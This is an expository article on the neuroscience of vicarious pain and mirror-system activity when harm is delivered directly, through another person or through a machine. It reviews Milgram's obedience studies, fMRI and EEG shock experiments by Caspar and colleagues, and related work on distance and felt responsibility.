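# Vicarious pain and mirror-system activity when harm is done through a machine or another person

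## What is measured when a person sees pain they have caused

Vicarious pain is a person's response to seeing someone else in pain. Neuroscientists study it by recording brain activity while volunteers watch, for example, a knife cutting a hand or a face contorting in pain. They find that several of the regions active while the volunteers watch are also active when the volunteers are in pain themselves. In most of these studies, the volunteers had no part in causing the pain they see. In a smaller number, the volunteers did cause it, and researchers test whether their response depends on how they caused it.

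*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a person's brain responds less to the sight of a shock she has caused when someone or something else carries out her decision. A volunteer lies in a brain scanner with two buttons and watches live video of a second volunteer's left hand in a nearby room. If she presses one of the buttons, he receives a short electric shock that makes his hand twitch, and she earns five cents. In one arrangement, her press triggers the shock directly. In another, it lights up a button in front of an assistant, who presses it to deliver the shock. In a third, a mechanical device replaces the assistant. The shock is equally strong each time, and she sees the same hand twitch. The study was designed with chains of command in mind, particularly in armies, where drones, missiles and robots increasingly occupy the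 bottom of the chain.

### Pain regions and action regions

From here on, "vicarious pain response" means the brain activity evoked by seeing another person's pain, measured as the difference between painful and non-painful events. Much of it arises in the anterior insula (the front part of a fold of cortex buried in the side of the brain), the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner face of each hemisphere) and the secondary somatosensory cortex, or SII, which handles touch. Besides evidence from brain scans, Caspar and colleagues cite recordings from electrodes inside the human insula, where activity rose and fell with how much pain people thought they were seeing. They also cite work showing that the anterior cingulate in rats contains neurons that respond both to the animal's own pain and to another rat's. When experimenters silenced that region, rats choosing between two rewarded actions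 became less sensitive to the harm one action did to a neighbour.

The mirror system is a set of brain regions active both when a person performs an action and when the person sees someone else perform it. In humans, it is mainly in the inferior frontal gyrus and the inferior parietal lobule. It is named after mirror neurons, which researchers found in the corresponding regions of the monkey brain.

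The vicarious pain response concerns sensation and feeling, and the mirror system concerns action. A single trial can engage both, because the woman in the scanner sees a finger press a button in one corner of her screen and a hand twitch in another. The literature often treats the two as one. Ferguson, De Lillo and colleagues (2024), in *Neural empathy mechanisms are shared for physical and social pain*, describe the mirror neuron system as a network that serves both the understanding of actions and empathy with pain. This is partly justified, because a meta-analysis of almost a hundred fMRI experiments, which Caspar and colleagues cite, found that two mirror-system regions, the inferior frontal gyrus and inferior parietal lobule, also respond when people merely watch pain. A weaker response in the inferior parietal lobule could therefore mean less processing of the pain or less processing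 of the movement that signalled it.

### The common procedure

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from variants of one procedure. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, designed it partly to avoid a weakness in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram's volunteers gave supposedly severe shocks to a man who was acting, and it remains unclear how many of them believed the shocks were real. In the newer procedure the pain is real, and both members of a pair feel it because they swap roles halfway through. In the 2016 version, the pair sat face to face across a table and earned five pence a shock. The 2022 version put a wall and a camera between them.

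Two strangers arrive together and consent in each other's presence. They draw cards to decide who is the victim first, and may swap if they prefer. The experimenters fix two electrodes to the left hand, over a thumb muscle, so that the current also causes a visible twitch. They raise the current one milliampere at a time, asking whether it is uncomfortable, whether it is painful and whether they may go higher, until the person finds it mildly painful. The victim then lays the hand on a black sheet under the camera and watches a neutral documentary to pass the time.

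Each trial in the scanner begins with a cross on the screen for eight to twelve seconds. The participant then hears a recording of the experimenter's voice, which either tells her "you can decide" or orders a shock or no shock. The experimenters recorded each sentence six times with small variations and added intercom noise so that it would pass for live speech. A red rectangle marked "shock" and a green one marked "no shock" then appear. They change sides at random, which keeps her from preparing a finger movement before she sees them. She presses a button, and if someone or something else is to carry out the order, she sees the matching button on a second button box light up and go down. The outcome, a shock or no shock, follows 2.5 to 6 seconds after her own press. An arrow appears three quarters of a second before the outcome to remind her to look at the hand. On six of every thirty trials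 she also rates how painful the event looked, which gives her another reason to watch. Each condition has sixty trials.

People and machines fill four roles in these experiments. A direct actor is the person whose own button press delivers the shock, whether by free choice or on the experimenter's orders. A commander freely decides whether to do harm and orders someone or something else to do it. An intermediary passes on someone else's order; in the 2022 experiments, the experimenter ordered a shock on half the intermediary's trials. The executor is the person or machine that carries out the order, and executors always obeyed. The human executor was a confederate whom participants knew to be part of the experimenter's team, and the machine was a plain button-pressing device with no humanlike features.

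The 2022 scanner experiment did not include direct actors, because another condition would have lengthened sessions that were already long. For direct actors, it relies on an earlier study by the same group, *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2020). The 2022 team copied that study's sequence of events exactly.

Free choice creates its own problems. In the 2016 study, among direct actors who had first served as victims, those who had received many shocks also gave many, so some of the harm was probably retaliation. (In 2022 Caspar and colleagues found no evidence that it mattered who went first.) Participants who almost never choose to shock also produce too few painful events to analyse, so the brain data from the scanner experiment cover only people who were willing, at least occasionally, to hurt a stranger for five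 cents. Of the forty participants, twelve were excluded from the brain analysis because they had given fewer than five shocks per condition, and other exclusions left twenty-three.

### From blood flow to a pain score

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises where neurons have been active. The 2022 experiment took an image every 1.7 seconds and divided the brain into voxels, cubes about three millimetres across. The level in a voxel at any one moment means little, because every part of the brain is always active. Researchers therefore use a statistical model to estimate each voxel's response in a 1.5-second window around the shock and in the same window on trials without a shock. The difference between the two estimates is called a contrast.

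The subtraction removes what the two kinds of trial share, such as the arrow, the video and the participant's own press a few seconds earlier. It leaves all the differences between them, including the twitch and the five cents as well as the pain. Caspar and colleagues controlled for the twitch in a separate experiment using scalp electrodes. In that experiment, a painless shock moved the fingers of the victim's other hand, but the response to the painful shock was still larger.

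To compare two roles takes a second subtraction:

(shock − no shock, as direct actor) − (shock − no shock, as commander)

A smaller contrast between trials with and without a shock can come from a weaker response to the shocks or from more activity in the trials without them, so one has to look at the two figures separately. For example, if the response in some voxel is 5 with a shock and 2 without when a person acts directly, the contrast is 3. When the person gives orders instead, the contrast would fall to 2 if the figures were 4 and 2, but also if they were 5 and 3. In the second case, the shocks would evoke as much activity as before, and the trials without a shock would evoke more.

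A more general problem is reverse inference, which means inferring a state of mind from activity in a brain region. Shared pain activates the insula and the cingulate, but so do reward, arousal and anything that seizes attention, so activity there does not by itself show that a person is sharing pain. In an invented example, the insula is active in 90 of every 100 moments of shared pain and in 60 of every 100 moments when something has merely startled or pleased the person. If both kinds of moment are equally common, shared pain accounts for 90 of every 150 moments when the insula is active, or 60 per cent, which is only slightly above the 50 per cent expected without any brain data.

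The vicarious pain signature is an attempt to improve the measurement by using activity across the whole brain at once. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, scanned 238 healthy adults while they looked at pictures of hands and feet. Some showed an injury, such as a knife cutting a hand, and others a harmless counterpart, such as a knife cutting vegetables. A classification algorithm then searched for the weight for each voxel that, taken together, best separated scans recorded during painful pictures from those recorded during harmless ones. Activity in a voxel counts towards pain if its weight is positive and against it if the weight is negative.

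The weights worked well on people whose scans had not been used to train the algorithm. When two scans of the same person were compared, the one taken during painful pictures scored higher 96 per cent of the time. When upsetting pictures that showed no pain were compared with neutral ones, the upsetting pictures scored higher only 58 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. The main argument for using the signature instead of a single brain region is that it responds considerably more to pain in others than to unpleasantness in general. However, the participants had not hurt anyone and were only looking at photographs while lying still.

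To apply the signature to a new scan, researchers multiply the activity in each voxel by that voxel's weight and add up the products, which gives a dot product. A real scan has many thousands of voxels, but this example uses three invented ones. Each activity figure is a contrast, the activity with a shock minus the activity without one.

| | Weight | Scan A | Scan B | Scan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
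| Voxel 1 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Voxel 2 | +0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Voxel 3 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Score | | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For scan A the sum is (0.5 × 2.0) + (0.2 × 1.0) − (0.4 × 0.5) = 1.0. Scan B scores lower because voxel 1, which counts towards pain, is less active. Scan C has the same low score as scan B, but its voxel 1 is as active as in scan A, and the score is low because voxel 3, which counts against pain, is more active. Scan C has the highest total activity of the three. The score measures, in arbitrary units, how closely a scan resembles the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found, and a drop in it does not show which part of the brain changed.

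### Brain waves

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp, which show when brain activity occurs to the millisecond but only roughly where. Averaging the recordings from many repetitions of an event cancels unrelated activity and leaves a wave with characteristic peaks and troughs. The P3 is a positive peak about a third of a second after the event, and the late positive potential (LPP) is a slower positive swell that follows it. In the 2022 experiments, Caspar and colleagues measured the P3 as the highest point between 340 and 440 milliseconds after the shock. They measured the LPP as the average voltage from 440 to 900 milliseconds, split at 650 into an early and a late part. They used five electrodes along the midline of the head.

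As with fMRI, the measure is a difference, the voltage after a shock minus the voltage at the same moment when no shock came. All of these later waves were clearly larger after a shock. Two earlier troughs, the N1 and the N2, were not, so the researchers did not use them to compare roles. Researchers have not settled whether the P3 and the LPP reflect different processes, and some regard the LPP as a continuation of the P3.

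EEG also offers an indirect index of the mirror system. When the sensorimotor cortex is at rest, it produces a rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles a second, the mu rhythm, which weakens when a person moves and also when the person watches someone else move. The amount of weakening is mu suppression. Ferguson and colleagues calculated it as

(power before the picture − power during the picture) ÷ power before the picture × 100

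so that a rhythm that falls from 10 units to 2 has a suppression of 80 per cent. They showed 240 people pictures of hands and feet and found an average suppression of 82.0 per cent for painful scenes and 80.9 per cent for harmless ones. The difference was reliable but small. If the rhythm starts at 10 units, it amounts to 1.80 left over in one case and 1.91 in the other. It also appeared over the back of the head, where the cortex handles vision, which makes it hard to credit to the sensorimotor cortex alone. The EEG experiments on commanders and intermediaries did not use mu suppression, so what they offer on the mirror system has to come from the scanner.

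### Agency and responsibility

Besides brain activity, researchers measure how far people experience the harm as their own doing. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Felt responsibility is a person's explicit rating of how responsible they are for the outcome. The two can differ, as when a commander accepts full responsibility for a shock without any feeling of having triggered it.

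Participants rate their responsibility at the end of a block of trials by marking a point on a simple scale from "not responsible at all" to "fully responsible". In the 2016 EEG experiment, direct actors rated their responsibility at 87 out of 100 on average when they had chosen freely and at 35 when the experimenter had given the orders. These ratings may be biased, because people who have just hurt someone have a motive to play down their part, or to admit it because that looks better.

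Temporal binding is a less obvious measure, so it is harder for participants to skew. People tend to judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than the interval between an involuntary movement and its effect. Most of the papers call this intentional binding. In the 2016 procedure, the participant pressed a key and heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, at random, with an average delay of 500. If she had chosen the shock, it came with the tone. She then wrote down her estimate of the delay in milliseconds. In the first experiment, Caspar and colleagues found that estimates averaged 370 milliseconds when direct actors decided freely and 437 when the same people were under orders. The longer estimate means less binding, and by inference a weaker sense of agency. For comparison, the experimenter sometimes pushed the participant's finger down on the key,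 and the estimates after these movements did not differ detectably from those after ordered presses.

When the group adapted this task for commanders and intermediaries, they standardized each person's estimates using that person's own average and spread, because some people habitually name larger numbers than others. The delay of 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds now began when the executor pressed, but the participant judged the time from her own press. The interval she estimated therefore included the executor's reaction time, which makes a commander's estimates hard to compare with those of a direct actor.

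Temporal binding cannot be measured in the scanner with this procedure because blood oxygen levels rise slowly after neurons fire and take several seconds to peak. Zhou and colleagues shifted their analysis by six seconds to allow for this lag. If the shock came half a second after the press, the two responses would overlap almost completely, and no model could reliably separate the effect of moving the finger from the effect of seeing pain. The procedure therefore leaves 2.5 to 6 seconds between press and shock. But according to earlier work on which Caspar and colleagues rely, changes in the sense of agency no longer measurably shift people's time estimates once an effect comes more than about four seconds after the action. Caspar and colleagues so measured binding only in an EEG experiment, with different participants and delays under a second. No participant has provided both a signature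 score and a binding estimate, and it is not known whether the long wait itself dulls the response to pain.

### When a comparison finds nothing

Many of the comparisons in this field show no significant difference between two roles. With a couple of dozen participants, that can mean either that the roles really are alike or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. An ordinary significance test does not separate these possibilities, but the Bayes factor is meant to. It is the probability of the data if an effect exists, divided by the probability of the same data if it does not. A Bayes factor of 20 means the data are twenty times more likely if there is an effect, and 0.05 means they are twenty times more likely if there is none. Values between one third and three are weak evidence either way. A reader who thought an effect as likely as not beforehand would put its probability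 at 75 per cent after a Bayes factor of 3, and at 33 per cent after a factor of 0.5.

A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect one expected beforehand, and the 2022 paper used the default expectations in its statistics software. It also gives no Bayes factors for its voxel-by-voxel brain maps. Where such a map shows no difference between two roles, there may be no difference, or it may have been too small to pass the threshold.

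## The view that distance from the act weakens feeling for the victim

A person who hurts someone at close range with her own hand sees his face, hears him cry out and feels her finger move just before he flinches. These signals may stop her. According to the distance view, they evoke feeling for the victim, and each step between the two people removes some of them. The step can be physical, such as a wall, visual, such as a screen, or causal, as when another person or a machine completes the act. On this view, a sergeant or a machine that carries out an order puts the commander one step further from the victim, so both should weaken her vicarious pain response to a similar degree.

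The best-known statement of this idea is in Milgram's *Obedience to Authority*, his 1974 book on the obedience experiments. He thought it "psychologically easy to ignore responsibility" for anyone who is only a link in a chain and is far from its final consequences. His example was Adolf Eichmann, who was sickened when he toured the concentration camps but whose part in the murders required only a desk and papers. Milgram combines distance from the consequences with not feeling responsible for them. Much of the evidence combines them too, so it is hard to tell which of the two weakens feeling for the victim.

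### Bringing the victim closer

Milgram recruited townspeople in New Haven, Connecticut, for what he called a study of memory. Each volunteer played the "teacher" and was told to shock the "learner", played by an actor, for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a panel of thirty that ran from 15 to 450 volts. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four set replies, from "please continue" to "you have no other choice, you must go on". Milgram counted everyone who reached 450 volts as obedient.

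In the pilot studies the learner at first made no sound, and almost every teacher continued to the strongest shock on the panel. Milgram added protests because without them he had no differences in obedience to measure. He then ran four versions of the experiment, each bringing the learner closer to the teacher.

| Where the learner was | Teachers who reached 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, no voice, pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
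| Next room, audible protests and screams | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Same room, close behind the teacher | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Same room, teacher holding the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |

The figure in the top row appears in the first published report, Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). The counts in the other rows come from *Meta-Milgram* (2014) by Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, who checked them against Milgram's handwritten data sheets in the Yale archive. A Macmillan textbook table, *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, adds that the pounding came at 300 volts and the learner fell silent after 315.

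Obedience falls as the learner comes closer, as the distance view requires, but unevenly. A teacher learns far more about the learner's suffering from screams through a wall than from pounding, yet replacing pounding with screams reduced the number who obeyed by only one in forty. Most of the drop came when the learner moved into the room. The further drop from 16 to 12, when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand to a plate, could easily be chance, and holding someone's hand down is also a different act from pressing a switch while he sits behind you. The overall fall from 26 to 12 is harder to attribute to chance.

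The difference in results between Milgram's four versions may still have a cause other than distance. Tomasz Grzyb, a psychologist whose work Medical Xpress (2024) reported, points out that Milgram ran them as separate experiments at different times and compared them afterwards, and that the participants were all men. Grzyb's group wants to vary the spatial arrangement within a single experiment, which would show whether distance itself caused the difference. The original sessions also varied more than the published procedure suggests. Haslam and colleagues note that, on tape recordings, the experimenter often went beyond his four set replies.

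Distance from the experimenter also mattered. When he left the room after giving his instructions and could be reached only by telephone, 9 of 40 teachers went to the end, compared with 25 when he stayed. *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) summarises a re-examination of the experiments by researchers at SWPS University, which found that obedience rose when the experimenter was nearby and fell when the learner was. So closeness increased the influence of whoever was nearby, including the experimenter, and did not work only by arousing sympathy for the victim.

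The psychologists Reicher, Haslam and Smith suggest that teachers continued when the arrangement led them to identify with the experimenter and his science, and stopped when it led them to identify with the learner, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts*. Sitting in the same room as the learner might well encourage teachers to identify with the learner. If so, distance matters only because it affects whom teachers identify with, and they could still identify with a victim on the other side of a wall.

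None of these experiments measured feeling. Milgram recorded which switches people pressed, and many of those who obeyed protested as they did so. A teacher who reached 450 volts with the learner in the next room may have felt as much for him as a teacher who refused with the learner in the same room, but may have found it easier to go on.

### A colleague at the switch

In another of Milgram's variations, the learner stayed in the same place, but the volunteer only read out the word pairs while a second teacher, secretly working with Milgram, gave the shocks. Of the 40 volunteers, 37 (92.5 per cent) continued to the end.

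The learner was in the next room, as in the version with audible protests, where 25 of 40 volunteers had obeyed. The volunteer therefore saw and heard as much of the victim as in that version, but he no longer pressed the switch himself. If the rise from 25 to 37 reflects distance at all, it reflects causal distance, the kind that separates a commander from a direct actor.

The presence of an obedient colleague might explain some of the rise, since people tend to follow one another. Milgram tested something close to this by having two actors, posing as fellow teachers, urge the volunteer to obey while he worked the switch himself. Of 40 volunteers, 29 continued to the highest shock, slightly more than the 25 who did so alone but well short of the 37 who did so when a colleague worked the switch.

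Haslam and colleagues tried to separate such influences statistically. They combined 21 of Milgram's versions, with 740 participants, coded each version for fourteen features and estimated how each feature related to obedience with the others held constant. Both the learner's closeness and the indirectness of the teacher's role had independent effects. The coefficient for indirectness was 2.22 on a logarithmic scale, so an indirect role multiplied the odds of going to the end by about nine (*e*^2.22 ≈ 9.2). The raw odds differ by a similar factor. They were 37 to 3, or about 12 to 1, with a colleague at the switch, and 25 to 15, or about 1.7 to 1, with the volunteer at the switch. But the colleague variation was the only one of the 21 that they coded as indirect, so this estimate depends on forty people in one arrangement.

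In 1974, Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann adapted Milgram's procedure to more closely resemble a chain of command. One person, the transmitter, passed on the experimenter's order to give a shock, and another, the executant, carried it out. Transmitters obeyed more often than executants.

Both results are equally good evidence for the distance view and for accounts based on responsibility, because each experiment changed distance and blame together. Someone who moves one step back from the switch also gains someone to blame, and Milgram's volunteers excused themselves by saying that the responsibility belonged to the man who pulled the switch. Accounts based on responsibility include Milgram's own "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of another's will, and Albert Bandura's "displacement of responsibility".

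The series with the approaching learner is more useful on this point. In all four versions the teacher worked the switch alone with the experimenter beside him, so bringing the learner closer did not remove anyone he could blame. This is reasonable evidence that physical and sensory distance itself matters. But the series did not vary causal distance, and when Milgram did vary it, participants had another person to blame.

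### Killing by remote control

One way to remove the scapegoat is to use a machine throughout and vary only where it is. Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, did this with insects, prompted by the growing use of armed drones. As described in CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), an announcement from his university, he and his colleagues asked more than 330 students to test a machine that supposedly killed ladybugs. They told the students that it might be useful for producing dye or biological samples on an industrial scale. Each student used a remote control to run a conveyor belt that carried the insects into a grinder. (The researchers did not in fact intentionally kill any.)

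Some students worked in the same room as the machine. Others operated it over Skype, some believing it was elsewhere in California and others that it was across the country in Virginia. Everyone had to kill at least two insects to test the machine properly, and could then kill as many as they liked. The students on Skype killed more than those in the same room. Whether they thought the machine was in California or Virginia made little difference.

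Rutchick was surprised that the extra miles did not matter, but this result fits easily with the distance view, which concerns the signals that reach a person. The Skype picture would be much the same from either state. The experiment also avoids the main problem with the colleague at the switch. Every student used the same kind of control, and the same kind of belt and grinder did the rest, so the students on Skype had no extra person to blame.

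A higher count over Skype could come from weaker feeling or from weaker belief that the insects were real. A student who sees insects a few feet away has less reason to doubt that they are real than one who sees them on a video call, and anyone who suspected a trick would have had less reason to hold back.

There is little evidence on feeling itself. Students who killed more insects reported fewer negative emotions about it. Rutchick interprets this to mean that remoteness may both promote killing and soften its emotional consequences. But people who are not troubled by killing are also likely to kill more, however far away the machine is. Ladybugs also give no visible sign of pain, so the experiment does not show how much distance would matter when seeing the victim's pain is the main thing holding a person back.

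### Pain seen on a screen

If losing sight and sound of a victim weakens feeling for him, seeing him on a screen should produce a weaker brain response than sitting opposite him. A group at the University of Lübeck has run two related experiments. In the first, led by Pauline Petereit, participants watched another person receive painful shocks either face to face or over a live video call. The second, reported in *Empathy for pain persists across live two-way video interactions* (Heimann, Petereit and colleagues, 2026), compared a live video call with a recording. Both conditions in the second experiment used a screen, so only the first tests the effect of a screen.

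The researchers recruited 35 students, 28 of them women, for the 2026 experiment and had usable EEG recordings of 31 as observers. The observer saw the other student's head, upper body and left hand. Each condition had eighty shocks at twenty strengths, from barely noticeable to what the recipient had rated extremely painful. On half the trials, the observer estimated the pain and rated how unpleasant it was to watch.

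The researchers measured mu suppression and frontal theta in the brain. Frontal theta is a slow rhythm over the front and middle of the head that may originate in the cingulate cortex and grows stronger as the observed pain increases. They also measured bodily coupling, meaning whether the observer's skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and the intervals between the observer's heartbeats followed those of the person in pain.

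| Measure | Live video compared with face to face | Recording compared with live video |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging the other's pain | No difference found | No difference found |
| Strength of frontal theta | Weaker | No reliable difference |
| Timing of the theta peak | 172 milliseconds later | 252 milliseconds later |
| Mu suppression | No difference found | No difference found |
| Skin conductance coupling | Weaker | No difference found |
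| Heartbeat coupling | No difference found | No difference found |

The results in the left-hand column give the distance view some support. Putting a screen between two people reduced one brain response and one bodily response to pain, although observers judged the pain just as accurately and found it just as unpleasant. Whether the person on the screen was live made little further difference. Observers did notice the difference, since they felt that the live call was more immediate and closer.

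Heimann and colleagues report Bayes factors below 0.001 for theta, mu and both forms of coupling, but these figures probably overstate the case against an effect. They come from an approximation that penalises a more complex model more heavily as the number of observations grows, and the EEG analysis used over four thousand trials from only 31 people. The researchers say that theta tended to be weaker for recordings and that the difference might have been significant in a larger study.

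The delays in the theta peak call for similar caution. Heimann and colleagues noticed the delay while exploring their data, then checked the earlier experiment and found a smaller one. They report a *p* value of 0.033 for this smaller delay, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the delay is real, it may reflect slower attention to someone who cannot look back, rather than less feeling for them.

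Mu suppression, the measure of mirror-system activity, did not increase with the other person's pain in either experiment, so neither experiment could have shown that a screen weakens that response. Heimann and colleagues suggest this was because observers relied mainly on facial expressions and saw little movement. They also cite earlier research on infants, adults and monkeys that found stronger motor responses to live actions than to actions on video. For the mirror system, those findings support the distance view more directly, though the actions did not hurt anyone.

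A partition can have a similar effect to a screen. In *Convergence of physiological responses to pain during face-to-face interaction*, 36 pairs of strangers received painful heat at the same time, either facing each other or with a partition that hid most of the partner's reactions. When they were face to face, the weaker bodily response moved towards the stronger one, and the partners' responses became more alike than they did with the partition. But both partners were in pain, so their shared response may partly have been alarm about what was happening to them both.

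In all three experiments, the participants watched or endured pain that they had not caused. In the 2026 study, the researchers also asked them to sit still and not talk, so they could do little about what they saw. Someone who has caused the pain may look more closely because she is responsible for it, or look away for the same reason, and a screen makes looking away easier. No one has compared the brain responses of people who deliver shocks face to face with those of people who deliver the same shocks over video.

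Remote court hearings are a rough substitute for a direct test of this view, because judges decide what happens to people they see on video. *Empathy and Remote Legal Proceedings* (Bandes and Feigenson, 2022) reviews pre-pandemic studies in which remote bail and immigration hearings left the people concerned at a disadvantage. Some readers infer from these studies that judges feel less empathy for a person on a screen, but the disadvantage could have other causes. A remote hearing may make it harder to consult a lawyer or present evidence, and either problem could lead even a fully sympathetic judge to rule against someone.

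Some evidence suggests that people who do harm can also distance themselves from the victim when the arrangement stays the same. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, scanned 25 participants who acted directly and saw the victim's hand on the same kind of live video. When participants chose freely, those who gave more shocks had less activity in regions associated with thinking about other people. The researchers suggest that these participants may have been distancing themselves from the victim. The analysis covered the period from the spoken instruction to the outcome, so it concerns the lead-up to the act rather than the sight of the pain. The finding is also a correlation, and people who already think less about others may give more shocks. Still, it raises the possibility that a weak response comes from how a person deals with harm she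 has decided to do, however many steps separate her from the victim.

Commanders and intermediaries in the 2022 scanner experiment also saw the victim only on a screen. The screen may have lowered all of their responses, but it cannot explain a difference between the two roles. Milgram's approaching learner, Rutchick's insects and the Lübeck experiments all concern how much of the victim a person can see and hear, which did not change in the scanner. The scanner experiment therefore bears only on the causal part of the distance view, which has to explain why a person should feel less at the sight of the same twitching hand merely because someone else delivered the shock.

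## The view that felt responsibility sets the response

On the responsibility view, a person's vicarious pain response depends on how responsible she feels for the pain, and she feels less responsible when someone else had a part in causing it. A commander who watches a sergeant deliver a shock sees the victim's hand twitch as it would if she had pressed the button herself, but she might feel less vicarious pain because she can put some of the blame on the sergeant.

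On the distance view, acting through a sergeant or a button-pressing device should weaken a commander's response about equally. On the responsibility view, the device should weaken it less than the sergeant does, or not at all, because a simple device is hard to blame. Neuroscience News' *What Is the Effect of Hierarchy on Moral Behavior?* quotes a member of the 2022 team describing a machine as something "that you cannot defer the responsibility to". This is an assumption about how people think, and someone could still defer responsibility by blaming the machine's designer or suspecting that it malfunctioned.

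### Blaming a superior and sharing the blame

In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram proposed that people who enter a hierarchy stop seeing their actions as their own. In this agentic state, they still have a conscience, but they apply it to how well they do their job. They feel responsible to the person giving orders, but not for what they are ordered to do.

Albert Bandura treated obedience as one case of what he called moral disengagement. He argued that people usually refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but that they can avoid this self-condemnation in several ways. One is displacement of responsibility, in which a person attributes her actions to the authority that ordered them. Another is diffusion of responsibility, in which several people decide together, or each perform a small part of a harmful task, and none of them feels that the harm is her own doing.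 John Darley and Bibb Latané had already used diffusion in 1968 to explain why people who witness an emergency are less likely to help when they think others have witnessed it too.

The two accounts differ on when felt responsibility should fall. If Milgram is right, taking orders itself lowers it, so it should fall for everything a person does under orders, including harmless things. If Bandura is right, people disengage to avoid feeling guilty, so it should fall most when they are doing harm.

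Neither account fits a commander well. She decides freely, so she has no superior to blame and is not in an agentic state. She can still blame the person below her, as Milgram's volunteers did when a colleague worked the switch. But that colleague appeared to be another volunteer who could have refused, whereas the human executor in the 2022 experiments always obeyed. A subordinate who always obeys seems to deserve less of the blame than a superior who gives orders. Most of the evidence for the responsibility view comes from people who could blame a superior or a careless partner. The view applies to commanders only if having an obedient subordinate makes them feel less responsible in a similar way.

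### One person's mistake or two people's

In *Responsibility modulates pain-matrix activation elicited by the expressions of others in pain* (2015), Cui, Abdelgabar and colleagues varied who was to blame without giving anyone orders. Each participant lay in a scanner and played a game with a partner, who was in fact Fang Cui, one of the researchers. A row of five letters appeared for 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and both players had to identify the middle letter. If both were right, the partner received a harmless shock. If either was wrong, she received a painful one. The participant learned who had made the mistake, and a few seconds later saw a video of the partner's face as the shock arrived.

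A computer generated the partner's mistakes, and the videos showed shocks she had received earlier. Two of the 33 participants doubted the set-up and one felt claustrophobic, so the researchers analysed the other 30.

| Who made the mistake | Average number of trials | Felt responsibility (1 to 9) | Response in pain regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant only | 26 | 7.5 | Strongest |
| Both | 25 | 3.5 | Weaker |
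| Partner only | 44 | 1.3 | Weaker |

Participants responded more strongly to the painful videos when they alone had made the mistake than when both players had. The difference appeared in the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala, among other regions, and much of it lay in voxels that also responded when participants received painful shocks themselves. Participants had made a mistake and received the same negative feedback in both cases, so their reaction to their own error cannot easily explain the difference.

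The responsibility ratings are weaker evidence because the researchers asked for them an average of eight months after the experiment and reached only 18 of the thirty participants.

If felt responsibility sets the strength of the response, brain activity should have three levels, because participants remembered feeling more responsible when both players had erred than when only the partner had. Cui and colleagues found no reliable difference between those two conditions, although some differences, including in the amygdala, appeared at a looser statistical threshold. The victim's innocence would explain the pattern more simply. The partner had helped cause her own pain in both conditions with the weaker response, and she was innocent only when the participant alone had erred. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate responsibility from innocence, and they suggest adding a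 third player so that someone other than the victim could share the blame. This would also be closer to a chain of command, in which the victim usually has no say.

An earlier experiment by Leonie Koban and colleagues had a similar result. Activity in the anterior insula differed between painful and harmless shocks when the participant's error had caused them, but not when the recipient had caused them. However, participants had no task to perform in the second case and may have paid less attention.

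Responsibility usually combines making a decision with carrying it out. Lepron, Causse and Farrer (2015), in *Responsibility and the sense of agency enhance empathy for pain*, tried to separate them. Participants watched videos of people in pain, and the more responsible participants were for the pain, the more unpleasant they found the videos and the more their own facial muscles reacted. Making the decision accounted for most of this effect, though carrying it out also contributed. In a second experiment, participants also found the pain more unpleasant to watch when they had a sense of agency over it, even with decision and execution held constant.

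These measurements come from ratings and facial muscles, so they may not carry over to the brain responses in the scanner. If they do, the response should fall considerably in a direct actor under orders, because someone else has decided on the act, but little in a commander, who makes the decision and delegates only the execution. If a commander's response does fall a long way, then on the responsibility view most of the fall must come from blame she has shifted onto the executor.

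### The same shock, chosen or ordered

The most detailed evidence on orders comes from *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain*, which compared direct actors' responses when they chose freely and when they obeyed an experimenter. Lennon (2020), in *Obeying Orders Reduces Empathy-Related Brain Activity*, reports that the researchers recruited 40 people in pairs. PsyPost's *Brain imaging study reveals blunted empathic response to others' pain* (2021) reports that direct actors gave about 23 shocks in sixty trials when they were free to choose. Under orders, they gave shocks on half the trials. The experimenter decided how many shocks to order, so the increase shows only that participants would hurt a stranger more often when told to than they chose to on their own, although a University of Amsterdam news item presents it as people sending more shocks when coerced.

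The shocks were equally strong in both conditions, and the participants knew it, but they rated the shocks as less painful when they were acting on orders. A wish to excuse themselves does not explain this well, because someone who has freely chosen to hurt a stranger for five cents has a stronger motive to say it did not hurt much than someone who was following orders.

The vicarious pain response was also weaker under orders. It fell in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area spanning the insula and inferior frontal gyrus, and the middle temporal gyrus. It also fell in the dorsal striatum, a deep structure involved in choice and reward, and in the temporoparietal junction, which is active when people consider someone else's point of view. Whole-brain signatures of vicarious pain were weaker too, so the finding does not depend on any single region.

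Direct actors had no executor to watch, so paying less attention to an executor's button press cannot explain the fall in activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a mirror-system region. The fall may still reflect a weaker response to the movement of the victim's hand as well as to the pain.

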